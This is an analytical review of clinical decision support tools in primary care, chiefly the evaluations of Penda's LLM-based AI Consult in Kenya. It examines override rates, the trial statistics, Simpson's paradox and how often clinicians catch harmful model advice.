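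One obvious difference is how much support the staff received. In Tanzania, mentors visited every two or three months and called or sent group messages three or four times a month. The messages included each facility's antibiotic rate, so staff could compare themselves with their neighbours. EDAM's health workers had two days of training and occasional refresher sessions. The Cambodian team decided against close supervision and encouraged staff to use their own judgement, partly because a light programme would be easier to expand.

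ePOCT+ is also for children, while EDAM covers everyone from the age of one. Malaria is much rarer in Cambodia than in Tanzania, so fewer fevers there are easy to explain. EDAM uses the CRP test only for respiratory infections, whereas ePOCT+ uses it more widely. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* mentions a similar children's algorithm in Kenya and Senegal that had oxygen sensors but no CRP or haemoglobin tests. Antibiotic prescribing there fell by only 15–23%.

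Nobody knows how much each part of the Tanzanian intervention contributed. The feedback on antibiotic rates might have reduced prescribing even without the algorithm, and it might also have made some clinicians reluctant to record antibiotics. *Strategies Used for Implementing and Promoting Adherence to Antibiotic Guidelines* (Foxlee, Townell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies from poorer countries, most of them in hospitals. The great majority combined several measures, such as workshops, feedback and decision support, and only one compared the effects of the parts.

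Wynberg and colleagues' comparison of EDAM's low compliance with the Tanzanian trial is misleading. They write that "just 16.7%" of patients in the Tanzanian trial were not managed according to the protocol, but that percentage matches the share of unfinished records across both groups, including facilities that had no algorithm to follow. On that measure, a clinician who overrode every suggestion but filled in the last page would still count as having followed the protocol.

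### Fitting the advice to the patient and the place

Patients can follow referral advice only if they can get to a hospital. In Tanzania, clinicians using ePOCT+ referred children for admission, but only 17% of those whose families the researchers later reached had entered hospital within a week. In Rwanda, the figure was below 15%. Patients also often pay for care themselves. Such payments make up about 55% of health spending in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Implementation strategies for evidence-based management of type 2 diabetes* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

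A health worker who expects a family to stay at home even if referred may sensibly start treatment and ask them to come back the next day. This would count as a refusal in EDAM's data. The published results do not show how many of the 351 decisions against referral were made for this reason and how many were made because the health worker believed the patient was not very ill.

Health workers may also have to change a plan because supplies are short. Khan and colleagues reviewed 85 studies of diabetes care and found that drug shortages, heavy workloads and poor connections disrupted programmes in many places. One project in the review, mPower Heart, gave doctors and nurses at Indian community health centres decision support on a mobile phone. The reviewers class its clinical results as positive, but these don't show how often staff had to depart from the advice, or why.

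Sometimes the people in charge of a guideline adapt it before it reaches the clinic. Ten of the studies that Foxlee and colleagues reviewed used an international guideline modified for local conditions, for example by replacing an antibiotic that was too expensive or hard to get. If nobody does this centrally, each health worker has to find a substitute during the visit. The substitute may be a good choice, but the software has not checked its dose or whether it suits the patient.

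What patients want may also affect whether health workers follow the advice. Wynberg and colleagues describe a widespread belief in Cambodia that antibiotics help with mild illness, and people can buy them there without a prescription. A health worker might expect a patient who leaves without antibiotics to buy them at a shop. In the trial, only 6% of patients at the centres using the app said they had bought antibiotics in the following week, although more than half had already been given some during their visit.

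*The implementation, use and sustainability of a clinical decision support system* (Jeffries, Salema and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with clinicians in the UK. One general practitioner (GP) describes a patient with both asthma and heart disease. The software warns against beta blockers, heart drugs that can set off asthma, but this patient has taken one before without trouble, on a cardiologist's advice, and "the system doesn't know that". Another GP, with more than 300 patients on over 25 medicines each, could face 20 alerts in one medication review. This GP deals with the easy ones and leaves a note about the rest for next time.

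GPs may not have time to follow even good advice. They often renew prescriptions when the patient is not there, so if an alert suggests a different drug, they have to contact the patient and explain the change. One GP told Jeffries and colleagues that they "just haven't got the time for it". Some alerts in the system they studied were meant to save money, and overriding one of those may cost the health service a little but is not really a safety lapse.

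Experience changes how clinicians treat the advice. Morton, Santillo and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care*, interviewed 23 clinicians about a tool for asthma reviews. A nurse with 20 years' experience had gone against one recommendation and saw no need to explain her decision in the software. A research nurse wanted training on what to do when she disagreed with the advice. Several clinicians doubted advice when they could not see how the tool had produced it.

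Local teams can prevent some overrides by changing the software. The National Health Service teams in Jeffries and colleagues' study could turn individual alerts on or off, and one team introduced them gradually because its GPs had tired of pop-ups in an earlier system. Such changes take a lot of work, and updates can be slow. One pharmacist said a change to the approved drug list could take six weeks to reach the software. During that time, a GP who ignores the outdated advice may be following current policy.

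Interviews like these help identify health workers' reasons but are poor evidence of how common each reason is. Only nine of the 41 practices that Jeffries and colleagues approached took part. British GPs can also usually send a patient to a hospital that the family can reach, but nurses in rural Rwanda or Cambodia cannot count on this.

### Reading an override rate

Ford, Edelman and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers and facilitators to the adoption of electronic clinical decision support systems*, cite earlier findings that clinicians override or ignore between 49% and 96% of alerts. Their own interviews with 11 GPs show that such a rate is a poor measure of safety, because it counts mistakes and reasoned judgements alike. One GP had dismissed a warning that a patient was allergic to trimethoprim, an antibiotic, and prescribed it anyway. A pharmacist caught the mistake. Another GP disregarded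 a poor score on a memory test because the patient was severely dyslexic and had never been good at telling the time.

The reasons clinicians enter for overriding an alert are not always reliable. One GP told Ford and colleagues about an alert that would close only after the doctor had selected an action, such as calling an ambulance. The GP had to choose between recording something untrue and leaving a record that might look like negligence. Another GP described a sepsis alert that added a sepsis code to the patient's notes even when the doctor had judged that no urgent action was needed.

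A follow rate also depends on which advice is included. In Cambodia, health workers agreed with the app about referral for 84% of patients, but in nearly all of these cases neither the app nor the health worker recommended sending the patient to hospital. When the app did recommend referral, health workers agreed 6.7% of the time.

Health workers can agree with EDAM's advice without being influenced by it. A health worker who never looked at the screen and prescribed antibiotics at random to 60.5% of patients, the rate in the comparison group, would still agree with the app's antibiotic advice 47% of the time. Actual agreement was 62%, and some of the difference must come from health workers and the app responding to the same symptoms. Because EDAM guides the visit from the start, only the comparison with the other centres can show how much it influenced prescribing.

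Override rates indicate how much effect advice can have, since a recommendation that staff refuse 93% of the time will do little good or harm. A refusal rate that high also helps a manager see which recommendation to investigate. The danger signs may be too broad, the hospital may be too far away, or the staff may be missing serious illness. A manager can start to distinguish these causes by reading the notes of refused cases, asking the staff, and following up those patients as a separate group.

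The observed consultations in Tanzania came closest to testing clinicians' decisions against a reference standard. According to *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, antibiotic prescribing was appropriate in 81.9% of observed consultations at ePOCT+ facilities and 51.4% at the others. This is much better evidence for the tool than any measure of how often clinicians follow its advice. However, the result depends on who defines "appropriate". If the standard comes from the same guidelines as the algorithm, a clinician who overrides the advice for good reason will be marked wrong.

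## What software checking does to clinicians' errors and to patients

Override rates measure how often clinicians follow advice, but not whether they make fewer mistakes with it. That requires a comparison with similar clinicians who work without the software, which researchers have made twice for AI Consult, Penda's LLM tool. In 2025, physicians who read visit notes found fewer errors by clinicians who had the tool than by those who didn't. A randomised trial of 9,691 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, found no clear difference in patients' outcomes.

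### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues studied the tool's introduction at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in a "shadow mode" that stored the alerts without displaying them. The study covered 106 clinicians and a reported 39,849 visits, but the group totals (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without) add up to 39,579.

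108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study or the tool existed. For each visit they scored the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment, each from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onward, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

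Korom and colleagues report the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. The approximate error rates below are calculated from those two figures.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
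| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

One fewer treatment error in every 14 visits is a large gain for software that costs a few cents per patient. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 29,000 fewer treatment errors. But by the same standard, clinicians with the tool still made a treatment error in about half of their visits. This seems more likely to reflect strict rating than very poor care at a well-run clinic network, since only about 4% of the patients who answered a follow-up call said they were not feeling better.

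Agreement between the raters was also low. Two physicians independently scored 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement on whether there was an error had a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement makes the error rates unreliable, but it would not create a gap between the groups, because the raters did not know which visits involved the tool. If anything, it would make a real gap look smaller.

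A shared preference for fuller notes would be a more serious problem. The raters never saw the patients, so if a clinician explained when to come back but did not type it, the follow-up plan would appear to be missing. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the other group. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where better care is hardest to distinguish from better note-keeping. But clinicians with the tool also prescribed the wrong medicine less often, which longer notes do not easily explain.

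When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the notes instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was about 20% rather than 13%. They suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, meaning that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. The clinicians had been revising their notes until one language model stopped flagging problems, so other models from the same company might well rate the revised notes favourably.

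OpenAI, whose model was being tested, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis and writing. Two of the Penda authors, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda. These interests could not easily have biased individual scores, because the raters were blind to the groups, but they could have influenced which measure was chosen and how the results were presented. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* also points out that the full report is a preprint.

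### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

During the first month, access to the tool made little difference. Treatment errors were 4% lower with it, and the confidence interval ran from 3% higher to 11% lower. Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the notes was still red at its last check. It began at 35–40% in both groups, even though only one group could see the alerts.

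Penda then started what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others every week. Training sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Managers also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers', which surprised many of them. By the end of the study, the rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool and was still 40% among the others. The most responsive tenth of clinicians left almost nothing in red, while the least responsive improved at first and then slipped back.

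Coaching may explain much of the larger reduction in errors after 1 March, but the study cannot separate its effect from those of other changes. Penda had also made the software much faster during the first month, so alerts appeared while they were still useful, and clinicians had had time to practise. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the reduction for tests was slightly larger in the first month (14%) than afterwards (10%).

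Like an override rate, the left-in-red rate counts both warnings that clinicians rejected for a reason and warnings they ignored. Ranking clinicians by it therefore rewards them for clearing the software's warnings, and Penda's programme gave no matching credit for sound refusals.

### What happened to the patients in 2025

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily produce this difference. More than 60% of patients did not answer, so even a larger difference would be weak evidence.

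How patients feel about a visit can also be a poor guide to its quality. Patients given a medicine that the raters considered inappropriate were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A tool that persuades clinicians to withhold unnecessary antibiotics might therefore make patients slightly less content.

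Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, which describe individual cases but do not show how often patients were harmed. Two of the patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The software, running in shadow mode, had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. Red alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but the visit took place early in the first month, when alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

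In three other cases, the tool was running but failed to suggest a safer course. It missed a wrong diagnosis of peptic ulcer in a child, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. Such reports depend on staff noticing a problem, so they would tend to miss harm from advice that looked reasonable to everyone.

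### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues began their trial at all 16 Penda clinics on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice during the tool's development, but had no part in designing, analysing or reporting the trial.

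The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in, and a third decided if they disagreed.

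Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinical officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

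The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with the tool. The adjusted ratio comes from a statistical model that lets each clinic and each clinical officer have a different underlying failure rate, so it mostly compares patients within the same clinic. The two ratios can fall on opposite sides of 1 if the groups are spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates, as in this invented example.

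| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 failures in 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 failures in 500 (0.8%) | 10 failures in 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 failures in 1,500 (2.3%) | 30 failures in 1,500 (2.0%) |

Patients do better with the tool at both clinics. It looks worse overall only because most of the patients seen with it were at clinic A, where failure is more common with or without the tool. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

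The trial's two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others, while Pipeline saw 2% and 13%. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. The 2025 study had split the clinicians within each clinic, but the trial's published methods include no such balancing, and with about six officers per clinic, large imbalances could easily arise by chance.

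Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal or give the number of failures at each clinic, so this account is an inference. It fits their estimates for individual clinics, since 14 of the 16 favour the tool. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because their model pulls the estimates for small clinics towards the overall average. Differences between officers may also have contributed, because one busy officer with many failures affects the raw total a great deal but has less influence in the model.

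The adjusted figure is the better one to use, but it depends on only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic. It is the model's estimate that the odds of failure would have been 23% lower in comparable circumstances. The number of failures did not decrease, although the American broadcaster NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other, which is another small weakness. These are tiny fractions of the whole, but the difference of 32 is not trivial next to about 100 failures in each group.

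### How many patients a trial would need

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few interventions in primary care halve the rate of any outcome, and the confidence interval makes a halving unlikely here. The failure rate without the tool was 2.0%, exactly what they had planned for, although they say that failures were rarer than expected and that this limited the trial's precision. The trial was too small because any real benefit was probably much less than a halving.

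A common approximation shows how quickly the numbers grow:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the tool, and 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because the difference between the rates is squared, detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many patients. The trial's planners multiplied their result by 1.5, because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, and allowed for losing 10% of patients. With both allowances, the formula gives the totals below.

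| Outcome | Rate without the tool | Reduction to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | One half | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | One quarter | 36,000 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.37% | One half | 43,000 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.37% | One quarter | 200,000 |

The trial aimed to enrol 9,000 patients, slightly more than the formula gives for the effect it was designed to detect. After the trial's safety board first met, PATH hired two outside academics to calculate how many more patients it would need to study serious events as well. They found that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000.

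Besides the rarity of some outcomes, the kinds of illness seen in primary care make benefits to patients hard to measure. Many patients have illnesses that pass without treatment, as Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Better reasoning about a cold changes little for the patient. Better reasoning about a chronic disease such as high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later, but a telephone call on day 14 is too early to detect that benefit.

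Some features of the trial probably also made the tool's effect look smaller. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so there was less to improve. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. Many officers in the group without the tool had probably just used it for up to 11 weeks in the earlier study. Korom and colleagues thought clinicians in that study were learning to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. If so, those officers brought some of the tool's benefit into the comparison group.

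The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Over 400,000 visits a year, that would mean 2,000 fewer failures, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. The model cost four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit would probably justify using it.

The evidence on safety has the same limits. During the trial there were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths across the clinics, and reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Among the patients in the final analysis, 14 in the tool group and 17 in the other went into hospital or died. If the tool caused no serious harm in 4,693 patients, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at 3 divided by 4,693, or about one patient in 1,600. At 400,000 visits a year, that would still allow about 250 cases. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in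 their summary, but they also caution that the trial could not rule out rare harms. (Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit.)

### Better notes, unchanged prescriptions

The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the note (1.68), and all three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. This result is stronger than the one from 2025 because the raters were independent Kenyan physicians and OpenAI took no part in the analysis.

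But the ratings depend on what officers typed, and the software let them copy parts of its advice into the record, so some of the improvement may be the model's own wording. According to the University of Birmingham, the raters did not know which notes involved the tool, though its phrasing may sometimes have given them a clue.

The tool made little difference to the specific decisions that the researchers counted. Among patients in the antibiotic analysis with a temperature of 38°C or more, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without it. The panel judged the decision to prescribe or withhold antibiotics correct for 42% with the tool and 46% without it. This analysis included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a sizeable effect.

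The analysis of high blood pressure included more than 5,500 adults. Officers newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of patients with the tool and 5.5% without it, and the confidence interval for the ratio (0.67 to 1.08) makes a worthwhile increase unlikely. Of the newly diagnosed patients, 17% started treatment when officers had the tool and 24% when they did not, although that difference could be due to chance. The tool also did not clearly change prescribing for malaria or the diagnosis of malnutrition.

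These results are hard to reconcile with a large improvement in diagnosis and treatment. The tool may have helped mainly with other conditions, since high blood pressure, diabetes and malnutrition account for a minority of visits. Or it may have improved how clinicians recorded their decisions more often than the decisions themselves. The published results are not enough to tell, but a count of how many plans changed in substance would help.

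Officers with the tool classed 50% of patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had identified some of these patients as already diabetic. The difference could also be due to chance, because they tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. About one in twenty such comparisons will look significant even where there is no real difference.

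Antibiotics cost an average of 15 cents less per patient with the tool, after adjustment. That saving is more than the four cents for the model, but the four cents exclude the record system, support and training. Since prescribing for fever hardly changed, officers may have been choosing cheaper drugs. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the trial's protocol, also included a plan to examine whether the tool affected decisions to refer patients for more advanced care. The article gives a referral result only for malnourished children sent to a nutritionist, and officers referred similar shares in both groups.

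### What clinicians did with unsafe advice

The panel's physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, reports an earlier panel's review of 1,469 records from 2024.

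They also recorded whether the clinician had followed it. Matching the numbers in the trial's flow diagram to its published totals gives this breakdown.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
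| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Clinicians fully followed 9 of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate pieces of advice, partly followed 16 and rejected 17. They rejected such advice more often than safe advice (40% against 22%), which suggests that they could sometimes tell the difference, but they fully followed about a fifth of each kind. With only 42 cases, the true rejection rate for unsafe or inappropriate advice could plausibly be between about 27% and 56%.

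The 16 partly followed cases are ambiguous because the table has the same category for a clinician who catches the error in a mixed reply and adopts only the good suggestions as for one who adopts only the bad suggestions.

If 1,000 visits produced 350 red alerts, about 15 would contain unsafe or inappropriate advice at the panel's rate, and clinicians would fully follow about three of those. Nobody reported a patient injury from any of the nine cases in the trial. The review covered only red alerts, so it cannot show how often a yellow alert was unsafe or how often a green tick appeared beside a dangerous plan.

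Advice can be safe but not very useful. Njeri, the clinical officer who credited AI Consult with catching a child's heart problem, told NPR that she finds about half of its recommendations helpful and that the rest are seldom wrong. Clinicians rejected 26% of the advice that the panel put in its highest category and 18% of the advice one step below, so they evidently judged it on something besides safety.

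### How far to trust the panel's verdict

The panel also judged whether each clinician's response to the alert had been clinically justified, and concluded that 716 of the 1,000 responses (71.6%) had not been. The breakdown of this figure casts doubt on the conclusion that clinicians usually handle red alerts badly.

When clinicians followed the advice fully, the panel considered 180 responses justified and 15 unjustified. These counts match the 180 pieces of safe advice and the 15 neutral or worse pieces that clinicians fully followed, so the panel seems to have judged these responses simply by the quality of the advice.

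When clinicians followed only part of the advice, the panel judged 487 of 573 responses unjustified, and these 487 make up two-thirds of the 716. At least 446 of them concerned advice that the panel had rated safe. If a clinician accepted a suggested change of drug but decided against an extra test, the panel could therefore have judged the response unjustified even if the test would have made no difference.

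The panel judged refusals even more harshly, finding 214 of 232 unjustified. Clinicians had refused 26 pieces of advice that the panel rated neutral or worse, yet it found only 18 refusals justified. So it must have faulted at least eight refusals of advice that it did not consider safe and appropriate. The panel may have had good reasons, for instance if both the advice and the clinician's plan were wrong, but the published results do not give them.

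Advice can be reasonable without being the only reasonable option. The physicians had only the records, so they could not know whether a drug was out of stock, a patient could not pay for a test, or the clinician had done an examination without noting it. They also knew what the software had recommended when they judged the response, which may have made the recommendation seem obvious. In the Kano study, too, physicians who only read the notes judged the plans differently from those who had examined the patients.

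Agweyu and colleagues do not report how often the panel's members agreed about the alerts. The raters in 2025 agreed only weakly, which is some reason for caution, although they were a different and much larger group. The panel's ratings of the advice are probably more reliable than its judgements of the clinicians, because it could check a recommendation against a guideline but had to guess at a clinician's reasons. A fairer review would have shown the physicians each final plan without the software's advice, and asked the clinicians why they had departed from that advice.

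## How often clinicians catch wrong advice

Physicians who reviewed 1,469 visits to Penda's clinics in 2024 found harmful advice from the LLM in 115 of them. In 48 of those visits (42%), the clinician did not act on it. This catch rate alone doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off, because that also depends on how often the advice is wrong, how many mistakes clinicians make without the software, and how many of those mistakes good advice corrects.

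### A formula for the final error rate

Let p be the share of patients for whom the clinician's own plan is wrong, and h the share for whom the software's advice is wrong. Let r be the rescue rate, for wrong plans that meet right advice, and m the misleading rate, for right plans that meet wrong advice. Then

final error rate = p − p(1 − h)r + (1 − p)hm.

Subtracting p(1 − h)r takes out the rescued patients, and adding (1 − p)hm puts in the misled ones.

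For example, take 1,000 patients, with p = 0.30, h = 0.08, r = 0.25 and m = 0.58. The clinician starts with wrong plans for 300 of them. The advice is right for 276 of these 300, and the clinician corrects a quarter of those 276 plans, which is 69. Of the 700 patients with right plans, 56 get wrong advice, and the clinician abandons the right plan for about 32 of them. The final error rate is about 26%, down from 30%.

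So clinicians who ignore three-quarters of the right advice and fall for more than half of the wrong advice still come out ahead. This is because right advice on a wrong plan is about five times as common here as wrong advice on a right plan. The software breaks even when rescues equal misleadings, which happens at

r = (1 − p)hm / p(1 − h) = 0.0325 / 0.276, or about 12%.

For a stronger clinician, whose own plans are wrong only 10% of the time, the same values of h, r and m raise the final error rate to 12%. With these values, the software helps only clinicians whose own error rate is above about 17%. This may underestimate strong clinicians, who are probably harder to mislead, but the formula can be used to calculate how much harder to mislead they would need to be for the software to help them.

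In this example, p is an assumption. The other three values are rounded from the review of Penda's records, but using them as h, r and m also requires assumptions, and the one about m is the most doubtful.

### Harmful advice in the Kenyan records

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu and colleagues, *Nature Health*, March 2026) covers visits from July to September 2024, when Penda's clinicians still had to press a button to get advice. They did so in 36,670 of 78,366 visits. The researchers sampled visits in which the clinician had asked for the longest type of reply, which gave several paragraphs on the diagnosis, tests, treatment and gaps in the examination.

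Penda recruited thirty Kenyan medical officers through a job advert to compare the clinician's first note, the model's reply and the final note. They attributed a change between the two notes to the model only if it matched something in the reply.

They had safety concerns about 547 of the first notes (37%), most often because the clinician had chosen an unsuitable medicine or had not considered an important diagnosis. In 253 notes (17%), they thought harm was at least moderately likely. The assumed p of 0.30 is between these figures. If p were 0.17, the worked example would show almost no benefit, although a fair comparison would also need to apply the stricter standard to the software's advice.

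The reviewers rated 99% of the replies as fully or mostly in line with local guidelines but found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8%. Only 14 replies got a lower guideline rating, so at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful replies were rated fully or mostly in line. Either a reply can follow the guidelines and still be wrong for the patient, or the reviewers applied one of the two standards loosely. If the first explanation is right, a clinician who checks advice only against the guidelines will miss most of the harmful recommendations.

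Some of the model's mistakes were easier to spot. It once read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

The next table shows how clinicians responded to harmful advice and to the model's helpful guidance on a risk in the first note.

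| | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted harmful advice (115 visits) | 25 (22%) | 42 (37%) | 48 (42%) |
| Reduced a risk after helpful advice (480 visits) | 67 (14%) | 51 (11%) | 362 (75%) |

Harmful advice therefore reached the final record in 67 of the 115 visits (58%). Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for these patients and found no injuries.

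According to the article's full text, clinicians fully removed a risk in 67 of the 552 visits in which they amended the note (12.1%) and partly removed it in another 51. The abstract wrongly says that they "fully mitigated" a risk in all 118 of these visits, and it gives 118 as 12.1% of the visits with amended notes when it is 21.4%. By coincidence, harmful advice also reached the record in 67 visits.

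If each of the 67 harmful adoptions counts as a visit made worse and each of the 118 reductions as a visit made better, the software improved 51 more visits than it worsened, a net gain of 3.5 in every 100. If only full adoptions and full removals count, it improved 67 visits and worsened 25, a net gain of 2.9 in every 100.

### Was the harmful advice more persuasive?

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance (58%) than on helpful guidance (22%). The 22% matches the 118 visits divided by all 547 first notes that had a safety concern. Excluding notes where the model gave no useful help raises it to 25%, the value of r in the worked example. That is still less than half of 58%, so if the comparison is fair, clinicians were worse than chance at telling good advice from bad.

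Comparing the two percentages probably isn't fair, because they measure different things. Helpful advice counts as followed only if the clinician changes something. Harmful advice counts as adopted if it appears in the final note, even if the clinician had written the same thing before asking the model. The researchers later audited the cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment from the clinician's first note. In such a visit, the model fails to correct a mistake the clinician had already made, rather than causing a new one.

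The overall figures also suggest that this happened often. In 62% of all visits, the model did not lead clinicians to change anything. Had they ignored harmful replies at the same rate, about 72 of the 115 would have had no effect, but the reviewers found only 48 that had none. The simpler explanation is that some of the "adopted" advice was already in the note, though harmful advice may have been unusually attractive to clinicians.

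Counting only full adoption and full removal of a risk also makes the gap much smaller, at 22% against 14%, and a gap of that size could be due to chance.

A clinician who does not follow a harmful suggestion has not necessarily recognised the error. Some of the 48 clinicians may have recognised it, and others may not have read several paragraphs with a patient waiting. The article includes one clear example of a clinician catching an error, in which the clinician overrode an unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. In another example, the clinician followed the model's advice and prescribed an antibiotic that the patient should not have had.

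The count of 115 is uncertain, partly because most records had only one reviewer. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major safety concerns. At the average rate, that reviewer would have found no more than about three, because nobody read more than about 120 records. The researchers acknowledge that many of the major cases were matters of judgement.

For these reasons, 0.58 is probably too high for m. But halving it lowers the final error rate in the worked example only from 26% to 25%, because wrong advice is uncommon. Doubling r to 0.50 would lower the rate to 19%. So Penda had more to gain in 2024 from getting clinicians to use good advice than from getting them to reject bad advice, provided that using more of the good advice did not make them less careful about the bad.

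### When the clinician and the software make the same mistake

The formula treats the software's errors as independent of the clinician's, meaning that the advice is as likely to be wrong when the clinician's plan is wrong as when it is right. This is doubtful when the software works from the clinician's note, which leaves out anything the clinician missed, such as a stiff neck. Unusual illnesses may also make both more likely to be wrong.

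The effect on the worked example is smaller than one might expect. Suppose the advice is still wrong for 8% of patients, but all of them already have a wrong plan. The software then corrects fewer wrong plans and makes no right plan wrong, and the final error rate is 24.5%. If all the wrong advice goes to patients with right plans, the rate is 27%.

The Kenyan data do not settle which is closer to the truth. The article divides all 1,469 visits into five groups: 803 with no risk, 118 in which the clinician reduced a risk, 420 in which a risk remained, 115 with harmful advice and 13 in which the clinician introduced a new risk unprompted. If no visit belongs in two groups, at most nine of the 115 harmful replies can have concerned a note that already had a safety problem. That is hard to reconcile with the audit, in which endorsing an existing error was a typical failing.

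Errors that the reviewer cannot see are a more serious problem. If the stiff neck is missing from the note, the plan and the advice both fit the note, and a physician who reads them will probably mark both as right. Suppose another 100 of the 1,000 patients have errors like this. The true error rate then falls from about 40% to 36%, not from 30% to 26%. The software helps the same number of patients, but it corrects a smaller share of the errors and none of the hidden ones, which can be found only if someone else examines the patient.

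### A second examination in Kano

Abaluck and colleagues studied 660 patients at the two Nigerian clinics between January and May 2025. Twenty-one health workers wrote plans before and after seeing the LLM's feedback. An on-site physician then took a fresh history from each patient and made an independent plan.

That evening or the next day, the physician read the health worker's two notes, labelled A and B, without being told which was written after the feedback. The physician judged each against their own knowledge of the patient. Both notes were by the same health worker about the same patient, so differences between workers or patients could not distort the comparison.

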